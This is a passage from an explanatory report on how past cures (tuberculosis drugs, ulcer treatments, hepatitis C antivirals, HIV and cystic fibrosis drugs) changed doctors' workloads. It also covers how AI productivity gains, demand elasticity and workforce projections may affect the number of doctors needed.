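Canada introduced the drugs in 1948, but its sanatoriums and tuberculosis wards kept growing until 1953, when they had 19,000 beds, up from 9,000 in 1938. This looks like the early peak in the model, although the drugs probably weren't the main cause. Canada had been short of beds for years and was still building.

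*The End Of An Era*, a history of Canada's sanatoriums, reports that the number of beds then fell quickly, from 18,977 to 9,722 in the ten years after 1953, while occupancy fell from about 90% to about 70%. Multiplying the two gives roughly 17,100 patients at the start and 6,800 at the end, a drop of 60%. The average stay shortened from just over a year to seven or eight months, which by itself would have cut the number of patients by about 40%. Fewer admissions account for the rest. By the 1970s most patients took their pills at home, and in January 1973 the Ninette Sanatorium in Manitoba was listed for sale in a national newspaper's classified advertisements.

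After the sanatoriums closed, medicine still needed doctors who understood lungs. According to the University of Glasgow's *A Significant Medical History*, respiratory medicine developed as a new specialty in the early 1970s, as tuberculosis cases declined. The specialty took over the remaining tuberculosis patients and concentrated on asthma, lung cancer and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Gordon Snider came to Boston University School of Medicine in 1968 to set up a lung section that was independent of tuberculosis treatment. Neither history follows individual doctors, so they don't show how many sanatorium physicians moved into respiratory medicine and how many retired.

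The United States also cut back tuberculosis control too early. As cases fell, the federal government reduced its funding, and many states and cities scaled down their programmes. The rate of new cases fell to 9.4 per 100,000 in 1984 and then began to rise, with outbreaks resistant to several drugs. HIV, homelessness and patients who stopped taking their pills all contributed. The rate fell again, to 8.7 in 1995, after the government restored the money and health workers began watching patients swallow each dose. Even when a curable infection is rare, health workers still have to find cases and make sure patients finish treatment.

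### Ulcers: an operation that was already disappearing

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the small intestine. For much of the 20th century, surgeons treated stubborn ones by removing part of the stomach or cutting nerves that stimulate acid. Two changes made these operations unnecessary. Acid-blocking drugs arrived in the late 1970s, and stronger ones followed a decade later. In 1984 the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the stomachs of ulcer patients. It turned out to cause most ulcers, and a course of antibiotics can cure them.

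Planned ulcer surgery began to decline long before the discovery of the bacterium, which is usually given most of the credit. *Five Advances for Benign Foregut Surgery in the Last 50 Years* (Watson, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) attributes the end of these operations by the early 1990s to that discovery. Exact counts show the earlier decline, both at 42 hospitals in *Time Trends in Peptic Ulcer Surgery in Sweden* (Gustavsson, Nyrén and Widman, 1988) and at Geneva's only public hospital in *Surgery of Gastroduodenal Ulcer* (Huber, Megevand and colleagues, 1998). The Swedish emergency figures cover perforations, in which the ulcer makes a hole in the wall of the stomach or duodenum, and the Geneva figures also include bleeding.

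| | Planned operations per year | Emergency operations per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1956 | 2,452 | 360 |
| Sweden, 1966 | 1,552 | 296 |
| Sweden, 1976 | 1,134 | 295 |
| Sweden, 1986 | 424 | 252 |
| Geneva, 1972–77 | 68 | About 36 |
| Geneva, 1978–91 | 36 | About 36 |
| Geneva, 1992–96 | 9 | About 36 |

Planned ulcer surgery was already declining before new drugs nearly ended it. In Sweden, planned operations had fallen by 54% by 1976, two years before the first modern acid-blocking drug went on sale there. In Rochester, Minnesota, they fell from 49 per 100,000 people a year in the late 1950s to 6 in the early 1980s, and *Trends in peptic ulcer surgery* (1988) also dates the start of the decline to long before the drugs. Gustavsson and colleagues concluded that ulcers had become somewhat rarer or milder, since perforations fell by 30%, and that surgeons had also become less willing to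 operate. In Geneva, drops around 1978 and 1992 coincided with the arrival of the first drug and the spread of antibiotic treatment. Surgeons there did only four planned operations between 1994 and 1996.

Emergencies were slower to change. The number in Geneva stayed level throughout, but *Decreasing incidence of peptic ulcer complications*, which covers the whole Swedish population, found that bleeding and perforated ulcers both became less common after 1988. The Swedish data are more reliable because one hospital's numbers are small. Doctors also learned to stop most bleeding through an endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera, so gastroenterologists could treat patients who would once have needed a surgeon.

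Few surgeons depended on ulcers for a living, at least by 1986, when 328 Swedish surgeons shared 762 planned ulcer operations, an average of 2.3 each. Huber and colleagues worried more about training, because young surgeons had lost the planned operations they used to learn on and now saw ulcers mainly in emergencies.

Other operations replaced ulcer surgery. Watson and colleagues describe how keyhole surgery made operations for acid reflux easier on patients, and how surgeons began to treat obesity on a large scale. The yearly rate of obesity operations in Australia rose 50-fold between 1994 and 2006. Weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide now threaten those operations too, and Watson and colleagues, who are surgeons themselves, predict that obesity surgery will probably disappear. Surgeons who also repair hernias and remove tumours can absorb that loss, unlike clinics that offer only obesity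 surgery.

### Hepatitis C: specialists lost the prescriptions

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly scars the liver and can lead to liver failure or cancer. The older treatment required months of injections, had severe side effects, and often failed. Since 2013, doctors have prescribed direct-acting antivirals, pills that cure more than 95% of patients, usually in 8 to 12 weeks.

Australia made the pills widely available in March 2016, and treatment numbers peaked early, almost exactly as in the model. *Australia needs to increase testing to achieve hepatitis C elimination* reports that an average of about 1,800 patients had been starting treatment per quarter, and that this rose by about 5,600, roughly quadrupling. The number of people treated per year then fell from about 32,500 in 2016 to 11,400 in 2019 and 5,500 in 2023.

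Specialists lost more of this work than other prescribers. According to *Prescriber trends*, an Australian monitoring page, gastroenterologists' share of treatment fell from 50% in 2016 to 19% in 2023, while general practitioners' share rose from 31% to 55%. Combining these shares with the yearly totals gives a less cheerful picture for both groups:

| Australia | 2016 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
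| People treated by gastroenterologists | About 16,200 | About 1,000 | −94% |
| People treated by general practitioners | About 10,100 | About 3,000 | −70% |

General practitioners have a larger share of a much smaller total. In *Viral Hepatitis Mapping Project*, MacLachlan, Romero and colleagues (2026) attribute only 34% of patients from 2020 to 2025 to general practitioners, 39% to specialists and 15% to nurse practitioners. They caution that the way prisons organise care may affect these figures, and 41% of the people treated in 2024 were in prison. The two sources disagree about which group treats the most patients, but in both, the share treated by specialists is falling and the share treated by nurse practitioners is rising.

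The American figures are similar. CIDRAP's *Hepatitis C is curable*, a report on a study in *JAMA*, puts the number of courses of treatment at 185,677 in 2015, the peak year, and 68,523 in 2025. Specialists prescribed 66.1% of them in 2015 and 28.3% in 2025. Their prescriptions fell 84%, from about 122,700 courses to 19,400, while everyone else's fell 22%, from about 62,900 to 49,100. These counts leave out pills that prisons dispensed themselves.

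In the model, the work falls because the backlog is gone, but in the United States it fell while most of the backlog remained. Between 2.5 and 4 million Americans are still infected, and only about a third of patients get treatment within a year of diagnosis. The roughly 69,000 treatment courses a year only match the number of new infections, so the total isn't shrinking. Meeting the country's elimination targets would take about 260,000 a year. Benjamin Rome, the study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *Dramatic Reduction in Prescribing of Hepatitis C Antivirals* that elimination will take "system-level changes, not just better screening".

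Australia has done better. The Burnet Institute's *Hepatitis C in Australia* (2025) estimates that 62,880 people still had the virus at the end of 2024, down from about 155,000 in 2015. Of the 129,233 treatment courses since 2016, 18,049 were repeats, because the first course had failed or the patient had caught the virus again.

Most of the world has hardly started treating its backlog of hepatitis C cases. WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026* estimates that 47 million people had the virus in 2024 and 0.9 million caught it that year, so the backlog equals about 52 years of new infections. Only 20% of the people eligible for treatment since 2015 have received it. Eleven million people knew they had the virus but weren't yet on treatment, so a shortage of diagnoses isn't the only obstacle.

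Liver specialists still had work after hepatitis C became curable. *MetALD*, a review, reports that the disease's share of American liver transplants fell from 31.2% in 2009 to 8.6% in 2022. But the total number of transplants rose by about half over those years, because more people with other liver diseases received them. By 2020, alcohol and fatty liver disease had become the leading reasons for a transplant, according to *Changing landscape of liver transplant in the United States*. *Estimated Burden of Metabolic Dysfunction–Associated Steatotic Liver Disease in US Adults* (Le, Tatar and colleagues, 2025) projects that fatty liver disease will affect 41.4% of American adults in 2050, up from 33.7% in 2020.

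Doctors also keep scanning some cured patients regularly, because the pills remove the virus but may leave a badly scarred liver, which can still develop cancer. *Assessment of Incidence of and Surveillance Burden for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* projects that liver cancers in Americans already cured of hepatitis C will peak at about 7,000 a year in 2031, or 35% of all liver cancers linked to the virus.

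### HIV and cystic fibrosis: longer lives, more years of care

Until the mid-1990s, people with HIV typically stayed fairly well for about ten years and died within a year or two of developing AIDS. Drug combinations that became available in 1996 stop the virus from multiplying but don't remove it from the body, so patients have to keep taking them. Someone who starts treatment early can now expect to live almost as long as anyone else. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, estimated that about 41 million people were living with the virus at the end of 2024 and nearly 32 million of them were on treatment.

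In the model, this increases D. Suppose 1,000 people a year catch the virus, and treatment extends the time they live with it from 11 years to 44. The number of patients eventually rises from 11,000 to 44,000. If each patient still needed the same hours of care a year, the total work would quadruple. It would stay level only if the hours per patient fell to a quarter.

Doctors spent fewer hours on HIV care, because a stable patient on one pill a day needs far less attention than a dying one. Hospitals closed their AIDS wards, and the work moved to outpatient clinics. In countries with few doctors, other staff took over much of it. South Africa has let trained nurses start patients on treatment since 2010, and could hardly have treated millions of people otherwise. But patients who would once have died at 35 now reach 65, when they also need care for heart disease, diabetes and cancer.

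Cystic fibrosis is changing in the same direction. This inherited disease fills the lungs with thick mucus and used to kill most patients in childhood. Modulator drugs partly correct the faulty protein behind it. Trikafta, the most effective combination of these drugs, suits about 90% of patients. The FDA approved it in 2019, and lung transplants for cystic fibrosis in the United States soon fell from more than 200 a year to well under 100. In the American patient registry, predicted median survival rose from 44 years for children born between 2014 and 2018 to 61 years for those born between 2019 and 2023.

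Because people have cystic fibrosis from birth, a rise in survival from 44 to 61 years would eventually mean about 39% more patients. Their specialists would have less work only if the care each patient needs per year fell by more than 28%. That is plausible, since many patients now rarely need to stay in hospital. The type of doctor they need is also changing. Paediatricians used to provide most of the care, but most American patients are now adults, some of whom need care in pregnancy, treatment for diabetes or screening for bowel cancer.

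### Childhood cancer and sickle cell disease: cures that need specialists

In the mid-1970s, about 58% of American children with cancer were alive five years after diagnosis. The figure is now about 85%, and most of these survivors are cured. But the drugs and radiation that cured them can damage the heart, lungs and hormone glands, or cause a different cancer decades later. A woman who had radiation to her chest as a girl should start breast screening at about 25.

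In 2006, Oeffinger and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 10,397 adults who had survived childhood cancer. Of these, 62% had at least one chronic condition, and 28% had one that was severe, disabling, life-threatening or fatal. The survivors' risk of a condition this serious was about eight times that of their siblings. They were treated between 1970 and 1986, when doses were often higher, so children treated today should do better.

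Follow-up can take more time than many cures. If 1,000 children a year get cancer, 850 survive, and each needs one hour of follow-up a year for 60 years, follow-up will eventually take 51,000 hours a year. At the survival rate of the 1970s, it would have taken 34,800 hours, so better treatment has increased follow-up work by almost half. Much of this work falls to family doctors, since few survivors keep going to a children's cancer hospital as adults.

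With the gene therapy Casgevy for sickle cell disease, most of the work comes at the beginning:

1. Specialists check whether the patient is fit enough, and discuss freezing eggs or sperm because the chemotherapy can cause infertility.
2. The patient has regular blood transfusions for at least two months.
3. A drug moves stem cells from the bone marrow into the blood, and a machine collects them over several days. Many patients have to go through this more than once.
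4. The manufacturer edits and tests the cells, which can take six months.
5. The patient has four days of chemotherapy and gets the edited cells back through a drip.
6. The patient stays in hospital for four to six weeks while the new cells grow, with a high risk of infection at first.

The procedure requires a hospital with a transplant unit. By September 2025, almost two years after the first approvals, only about 40 patients worldwide had received their edited cells outside trials, according to the manufacturer, Vertex. Price and insurance approval also slowed uptake, but the procedure alone rules out a rush like the one for hepatitis C. Vertex estimates that about 16,000 Americans have disease severe enough to qualify. Treating all of them within ten years, with five weeks in hospital each, would fill more than 150 transplant beds year-round.

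In an invented example, such a cure takes 200 hours of doctors' time plus 2 hours a year for the planned 15 years of follow-up, or 230 hours per patient. If ordinary care takes 12 hours a year, the cure starts to save time after about 19 years. It is still worthwhile for a young patient who would otherwise have decades of pain ahead. But it mostly saves time for emergency doctors and haematologists, while adding work for transplant specialists, who are scarcer.

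### Competing causes of death

People who survive one disease usually get another later. Demographers call these other diseases competing causes of death. To estimate the effect of a cure, they use a life table, which lists the chance of dying at each age. They set the death rate from the cured disease to zero, leave the other rates unchanged, and recalculate life expectancy.

Eliminating cancer would add only about two to four years to life expectancy, according to estimates from four countries. In *The price of curing cancer*, Gandjour (2021) calculated a gain of 3.25 years at birth in Germany. He also cites estimates of 3.6 years for girls and 4.1 for boys in the Netherlands, and two to three years in the United States. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* gives 3.84 years for men and 2.76 for women in Japan in 1995.

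The 3.25-year gain from a cure looks small because it is averaged over everyone. About a quarter of Germans die of cancer, so if only they benefit, they would gain an average of about 13 years each (3.25 / 0.25). The gain isn't larger because most people who die of cancer are already old, and many would soon die of heart disease, stroke or dementia instead.

These calculations are thought experiments. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, which uses the same method for Latin America, warns that such results are not forecasts. The method assumes that people saved from cancer would be as healthy as other people their age, but many have smoked for years, which also raises their risk of heart and lung disease. The true gain may therefore be lower.

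Gandjour also estimated that curing cancer would raise the average German's remaining lifetime health spending from €135,303 to €145,331, or by about 7%, not counting the price of the cure. Treating other illnesses in the added years would cost slightly more than the health system saved on cancer. Health spending includes drugs, beds and equipment, so it doesn't directly measure doctors' hours, but the result makes it unlikely that a cure for cancer would greatly reduce the total work of medicine. It would shift work from cancer specialists to doctors who look after old people.

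### When the work disappears, moves or grows

A cure eliminates a branch of medicine only if the branch depends on one disease or procedure, the cure is quick and lasting, and the number of new cases falls. Tuberculosis sanatoriums in rich countries met all three conditions. Most modern specialties deal with an organ or a group of related diseases, so a single cure is less of a threat to them. Liver specialists, for example, still have hundreds of other diseases to treat now that hepatitis C is curable.

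When a cure is much simpler than the old treatment, the work moves from specialists to other clinicians. Family doctors and nurses can prescribe a 12-week course of pills, but they couldn't have managed the old injections as easily. This can happen even if the number of patients doesn't fall, so specialists have reason to worry about a simple treatment even if it isn't a cure. Surgeons, for example, expect to lose patients to weight-loss drugs, which don't cure obesity.

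Doctors' work grows when a treatment keeps patients alive without curing them, or when the cure takes a long time and leaves lasting damage. Even an excellent cure can increase their work for several years if health systems seriously try to reach everyone who is already ill.

The effect of a type 2 diabetes cure on doctors would therefore depend on the kind of cure. A treatment like Casgevy would overwhelm the world's transplant units, and most patients would never get it. If the cure were a pill, most of the work would fall to family doctors, who already see most of the patients. Even with a pill, giving one hour of a doctor's time to each of the more than 530 million people with the disease would take about 330,000 doctors a full year. Patients whose eyes or kidneys were already damaged would still need their specialists afterwards.

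## How many doctors will be wanted: chronic illness, unmet need and cheaper care

Most of the diseases that fill doctors' appointments still have no cure, so for years to come the number of doctors wanted will depend mostly on how much care chronic illness takes and how much of that care AI can do. If AI lets each doctor treat more patients, a health system can employ fewer doctors or treat more people. A simple formula shows which to expect, but it depends on a number that nobody has measured well for people who now go without care.

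### Where doctors' time goes

In 2012 England's Department of Health estimated that people with long-term conditions made up about 30% of the population but accounted for half of all appointments with general practitioners and 70% of spending on health and social care. American spending is similarly concentrated. *Multiple Chronic Conditions in the United States* (Buttorff, Ruder and Bauman, 2017) found that 60% of adults had at least one chronic condition. The 12% with five or more accounted for 41% of health spending, which is about five times as much per person as everyone else.

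These figures overstate how much care is for chronic disease, because they include everything doctors do for a person who has one, even setting a broken wrist. In the American government's survey of doctors' offices, chronic conditions are the main reason for somewhat under 40% of visits.

Many of these patients have several diseases at once. In a study of 1.75 million people in Scotland, Barnett and colleagues (2012) found that 23% had two or more chronic conditions, as did most people over 65. The US Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) projects that the number of Americans aged 65 or over will rise from 58 million in 2022 to 82 million in 2050 (*State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025*).

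### The routine part of chronic care

Much of the work for a patient with one well-controlled disease follows a schedule. For the woman with type 2 diabetes, someone has to order an HbA1c test every few months, check her kidneys and eyes once a year, renew her metformin and remind her when she misses an appointment. Software can already do most of this, and Utah's pilot shows that a state may let it handle the renewals.

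Doctors don't get through all of this work now. *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care* (Porter, Boyd and colleagues, 2022) calculated that an American doctor would need 26.7 hours a day to give 2,500 adults all the care that guidelines recommend: 14.1 for prevention, 7.2 for chronic disease, 2.2 for acute illness, and 3.2 for notes and messages. If nurses, dietitians and other staff did everything they could, the doctor's part would fall to 9.3 hours. So nearly two thirds of the work doesn't need a doctor even without AI, but many practices can't afford the other staff.

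The rest is harder to hand over. Suppose the woman with diabetes is now 79 and also has high blood pressure, arthritis, weak bones and a chronic lung disease. When Boyd and colleagues (2005) applied the guidelines for each disease to a hypothetical patient like her, the patient needed 12 drugs in 19 doses a day, and some of the advice conflicted. For example, anti-inflammatory painkillers for arthritis can raise blood pressure, and steroids for lung disease can raise blood sugar and weaken bones.

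An AI system can find such conflicts in seconds. Deciding which treatment to give up is harder, partly because drug trials often exclude people with several illnesses, so there is little evidence for a doctor or a machine to use. Her goals also change as she gets frailer. A strict blood sugar target makes little sense for someone who may not live long enough to benefit, and a fall during low blood sugar could put her in a nursing home.

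Near the end of life, talking to the patient can be most of the treatment. Temel and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 151 people with advanced lung cancer to ordinary cancer care or the same care plus early meetings with palliative specialists, who treat symptoms and discuss what patients want. The patients who had the meetings chose less aggressive treatment at the end, yet their median survival was 11.6 months, compared with 8.9 for the others. Nobody has shown that an AI system could get the same result. The trial suggests that if AI saves doctors time, they could use it well by having more of these conversations.

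### A formula for the number of doctors

Suppose AI makes each doctor g times as productive, so that g = 1.3 means 30% more patients in the same hours. If the price of care falls in step, it drops to 1/g of its old level. How much more care people then use depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. Use rises by a factor of g^ε. Since each doctor now provides g times as much care, the number of doctors changes by

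g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1)

With g = 1.3 and ε = 0.2, this is 1.3 to the power of −0.8, or 0.81, so health systems need 19% fewer doctors. With ε = 1.5, it is 1.14, so they need 14% more. With ε = 1, the two effects cancel out, however productive doctors become.

| Share of the work AI takes over | g | Change in doctors if ε = 0.2 | Change in doctors if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1.3 | −19% | +14% |
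| 50% | 2 | −43% | +41% |
| 80% | 5 | −72% | +124% |

Better AI makes the effect larger in either direction, so people who agree completely about the technology can still make opposite forecasts about jobs.

The formula is too optimistic about demand for doctors in one respect. The price of a visit also covers nurses, rent and equipment, so it won't fall as fast as the doctor's time does. If the doctor accounts for half the cost, g = 1.3 lowers the price by only 12%. Even with ε = 1.5, use then rises by 20% and the number of doctors needed falls by 8%. The elasticity would have to exceed 2.1 for health systems to want more doctors.

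### What the RAND experiment measured

The usual estimate of ε, about 0.2, comes from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment. Between 1974 and 1982, the American research organisation RAND randomly assigned about 5,800 people to insurance plans that charged them between nothing and 95% of their medical bills, up to a yearly limit. Manning and colleagues (1987) reported that people with free care had medical bills about 45% higher than those on the 95% plan. An ε of 0.2 means that a 10% price cut raises use by about 2%.

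The experiment is still the best evidence on how insured people respond to medical bills. Taken at face value, its results clearly place health care among the industries where higher productivity reduces employment. But for several reasons it is a poor guide to what cheaper care would do for people who can't get care now.

Insured patients rarely pay the full price that AI would lower. If the cost of a visit falls from $150 to $115 but a patient's copay stays at $20, she has no new reason to go. Unless the insurer spends its saving on covering more people or more services, g = 1.3 means 23% fewer doctors are needed. The RAND figure is too high in this case.

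This elasticity is far too low where patients wait for care. A British patient pays nothing to see a general practitioner, so the main deterrent is the wait. Suppose 130 people want an appointment this week and the practice has room for 100. If productivity rose by 30%, the same doctors could see all 130 and none would lose their job, whatever the elasticity. Shorter waits would probably also attract people who had given up trying to get an appointment.

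In a place with almost no doctors, the problem is hours of travel rather than the fee or the wait. HRSA counts about 92 million Americans in areas with a shortage of primary care. The RAND experiment enrolled people under 62 in six places where they could find a doctor, so it left out places with almost no doctors as well as the age group that now needs the most care.

The experiment was also too small to change the supply of care. The doctors and hospitals at each site had many other patients and no reason to expand for a few hundred families. Finkelstein (2007) studied the introduction of Medicare, which insured nearly all older Americans at once, and found that hospital spending rose over six times as much as the experiment would have predicted. Cheap AI would likewise reach everyone at about the same time, so clinics might reorganise around it. But her study measured hospital spending,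 so it doesn't provide a value of ε for doctors' visits.

### What AI note-taking has saved

The other unknown is g. The best data on it come from AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the doctor's notes. In an early test with simulated visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that a scribe cut the time spent on notes by 69%, but savings in real clinics are much smaller.

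*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. Over two months, doctors given the scribe Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the saving per recorded visit may be larger. They also reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload, and said that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally".

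Results look better in a second randomized trial, which involved 66 clinicians in Wisconsin. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), the scribe saved an average of 21 minutes on notes and 30 minutes of after-hours work, and burnout fell by 20%. The hospital group then extended the scribe to more than 600 users.

Neither summary reports how many more patients the doctors saw, which is the figure that matters for g. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got a scribe. Those with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on notes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments and saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saw one more patient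 a week. Most of those with a scribe had chosen to have one, so they may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

An increase of 1.7% means g = 1.017. The formula then gives 1.3% fewer doctors if ε = 0.2 and 0.8% more if ε = 1.5, so scribes alone will hardly affect employment.

The time an AI scribe saves on each patient is too short to see another. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers timed 169 consultations in Singapore. The scribe saved 48 seconds of note-taking per patient, but the total time per patient did not change significantly. Doctors spent 77% of the visit looking at the patient with the scribe and 70% without it. A doctor with 20 patients a day would save 16 minutes of note-taking, enough for one more consultation if those minutes were consecutive and the clinic opened another slot.

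Plans that count on larger gains warrant caution. EMJ's *AI-Scribe Shows Major NHS Benefits* describes a British estimate that AI scribes could create up to £658 million of extra capacity a year. The estimate is based on each clinician seeing one more patient per shift. For a clinician working five shifts a week, that is about ten times the increase Rotenstein and colleagues measured.

AI also creates new work. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that AI scribes reduced workload and burnout among volunteers who adopted them early. Results were mixed for AI that reads images or gives clinical advice, and some of these tools increased workload. Clinicians have to check the software's output, but none of the 21 studies measured that burden directly.

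Patients who consult chatbots also give doctors more work. In News Decoder's *Does AI know more than your doctor?* (2026), the Toronto neurologist Manav Vyas says he spends more time "un-explaining", or telling patients which diseases they don't have. His colleague Alexandra Muccilli sees about 20 patients a day, and at least one tells her they asked a chatbot first.

Scribes are a weak test of how much AI could raise productivity, though. The doctor still conducts the whole visit, and the 16 minutes saved are only about a tenth of the time clinicians spend on notes. An AI system that took the history, proposed a plan and handled the follow-up could free far more time. Current models may be good enough for much of this, but no trial has yet measured how many more patients a doctor could see with such a system.

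### Official projections

HRSA projects that the United States will be short of 141,160 full-time doctors in 2038, about 14% of the number active in 2023. This projection has changed a lot between editions, and earlier versions appear in HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2022) and *Physician Workforce* (2024). The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) publishes its own range.

| Published | Projected shortage of doctors | For the year |
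|---|---|---|
| HRSA, 2022 | 81,180 | 2035 |
| AAMC, 2024 | 13,500 to 86,000 | 2036 |
| HRSA, 2024 | 187,130 | 2037 |
| HRSA, 2025 | 141,160 | 2038 |

The two organisations' projections aren't independent, because the consulting firm GlobalData helps to build HRSA's model and also prepared the AAMC's report. The AAMC represents medical schools, which benefit from talk of a shortage. *Why Health Workforce Projections Are Worth Doing*, from the AAMC's own Research and Action Institute, concedes that past projections "have not been precisely accurate".

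HRSA's main projection extends current patterns of care to a larger and older population, and none of its figures is a forecast of what happens with AI. HRSA's *XIII. HWSM Validation, Strengths and Limitations, and Improvement* (2025) lists AI among the trends that the model might not capture, along with weight-loss drugs that could make diabetes and heart disease rarer. Labour costs in the model also don't respond to a shortage, although a real one would tend to raise pay and draw more people into the profession.

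HRSA's *Health Workforce Projections Dashboard* also defines "demand" narrowly, as the number of workers required for the care that people will seek and are able and willing to pay for. This leaves out people who have given up on finding a doctor. The AAMC estimated that if underserved Americans had used care at the same rate as people with better access, the country would have needed about 202,800 more doctors in 2021, more than twice the top of its projected shortage range for 2036.

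HRSA's projections express a shortage as "adequacy", the supply of doctors divided by the demand for them. Becker's *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038* gives HRSA's figures by specialty, and the table uses three of them. Dividing 0.81, the formula's factor for g = 1.3 and ε = 0.2, by a specialty's adequacy gives the number of doctors wanted for each one available.

| | Adequacy in 2038 | Doctors wanted per doctor available, without AI | With AI (g = 1.3, ε = 0.2) |
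|---|---|---|---|
| Vascular surgery | 66% | 1.52 | 1.23 |
| Family medicine | 76% | 1.32 | 1.07 |
| Cardiology | 85% | 1.18 | 0.95 |

With the same AI and the same low elasticity, cardiology would have about 5% too many doctors, while family medicine and vascular surgery would still have too few. A national total wouldn't show the surplus or the shortages, and a cardiologist would need years of retraining to become a vascular surgeon. HRSA expects greater shortages outside metropolitan areas, and rural areas have struggled to attract doctors for decades.

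England's health service is counting on higher productivity. Its *Long Term Workforce Plan* of 2023 proposed to double medical school places to 15,000 by 2031. It also assumed that staff would become 1.5% to 2% more productive every year, partly through AI and less paperwork. Over 14 years that compounds to a rise of 23% to 32%, well above the service's long-run record. In July 2025 the government's *10 Year Health Plan* said that the service would need fewer staff in 2035 than the earlier plan had projected. If productivity doesn't rise as expected, the service will have planned for too few staff.

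Enrolment in American medical schools rose by 5.8% between 2020–21 and 2024–25, but most of the strong results for AI came later. The number of nurse practitioners rose by 38.5% between 2020 and 2024, and they may affect the demand for family doctors sooner than AI does. The AAMC Research and Action Institute notes that HRSA projected a shortage of 68,020 primary care doctors for 2036 and a surplus of 87,960 nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

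The number of doctors a country employs also depends on politics. Ahmed (2026), in *Why there aren’t enough doctors*, blames regulation for the small number in the United States. Germany has 66% more doctors per person than the United States, and Britain and France have 20% more. A change of 19% due to AI would be well within the existing range among rich countries with similar diseases.

### Do patients want a person?

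Many people say they want a human doctor. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports that people preferred a human provider even when told the computer was equally accurate, partly because they believed a machine would overlook what was unusual about them.

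This preference limits how much work AI can take over. Suppose AI could handle half of all visits alone, but 60% of those patients insist on a doctor. AI then takes over 20% of all visits, and g is 1.25 instead of 2.

People may stop preferring a person once they have used a machine. Ariel and Balicer recall that self-service lifts existed by about 1900, but operators kept their jobs for decades because passengers wouldn't step into an empty car, though hardly anyone misses the operators now. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. Evidently, many people accept a machine for at least some questions. Asking a chatbot about a rash is very different from letting one decide whether to stop chemotherapy, and the preference for a person will probably last longest in the non-routine part of chronic care.

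### Three forecasts and their assumptions

Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the *JAMA* article on AI working alone, predicted in 2012 that machines would replace 80% of doctors. He later spoke of replacing 80% of what doctors do, which would not necessarily mean 80% fewer doctors. If AI took over 80% of the work, g would be 5, and the number of doctors would fall by 72% with RAND's elasticity but would more than double with ε = 1.5.

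England's planners expect more care from a workforce that will grow more slowly than demand. Others hope AI will help people who rarely see a doctor. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million project to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Africa has about three doctors per 10,000 people, compared with nearly 40 in Europe.

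| | Far fewer doctors | More care from about the same number | Care for people who now see no doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | Well below 1, or AI provides the additional care by itself | Near 1, or a backlog large enough to absorb the saved time | High among people without access |
| Law | AI may diagnose and prescribe without a doctor | A doctor still has to approve most decisions | AI, or a health worker using it, may treat patients where there is no doctor |
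| Patients' preference for a human | Weak, or it fades with experience | Strong enough to keep a doctor in most visits | Matters little when the alternative is no care |

The strongest argument for far fewer doctors holds even if elasticity is high. The formula assumes that all additional care takes some of a doctor's time, which would no longer be true if AI could handle some visits alone. Suppose cheaper care doubles the number of visits from 100 to 200, but AI handles 120 of them without a doctor. Doctors would then handle 80, fewer than before. High demand for care protects doctors' jobs only as long as the law, patients or the nature of the work requires a doctor.

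For the next several years, the second forecast looks most likely in rich countries, because queues are long, almost every jurisdiction still requires a licensed clinician, and measured productivity gains are tiny. But all three conditions could change during the career of someone who enters medical school now and may work until about 2070. A country that bases its training places on today's shortages is therefore assuming that the law and technology of the 2050s will still require as many doctors.

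The third forecast could be true alongside either of the others, because a country can have too many doctors in its cities while AI treats people elsewhere who never had a doctor. Reaching those people would also create work for doctors. The International Diabetes Federation estimates that 252 million adults have diabetes without knowing it, and an AI system that found them would send many to a doctor.
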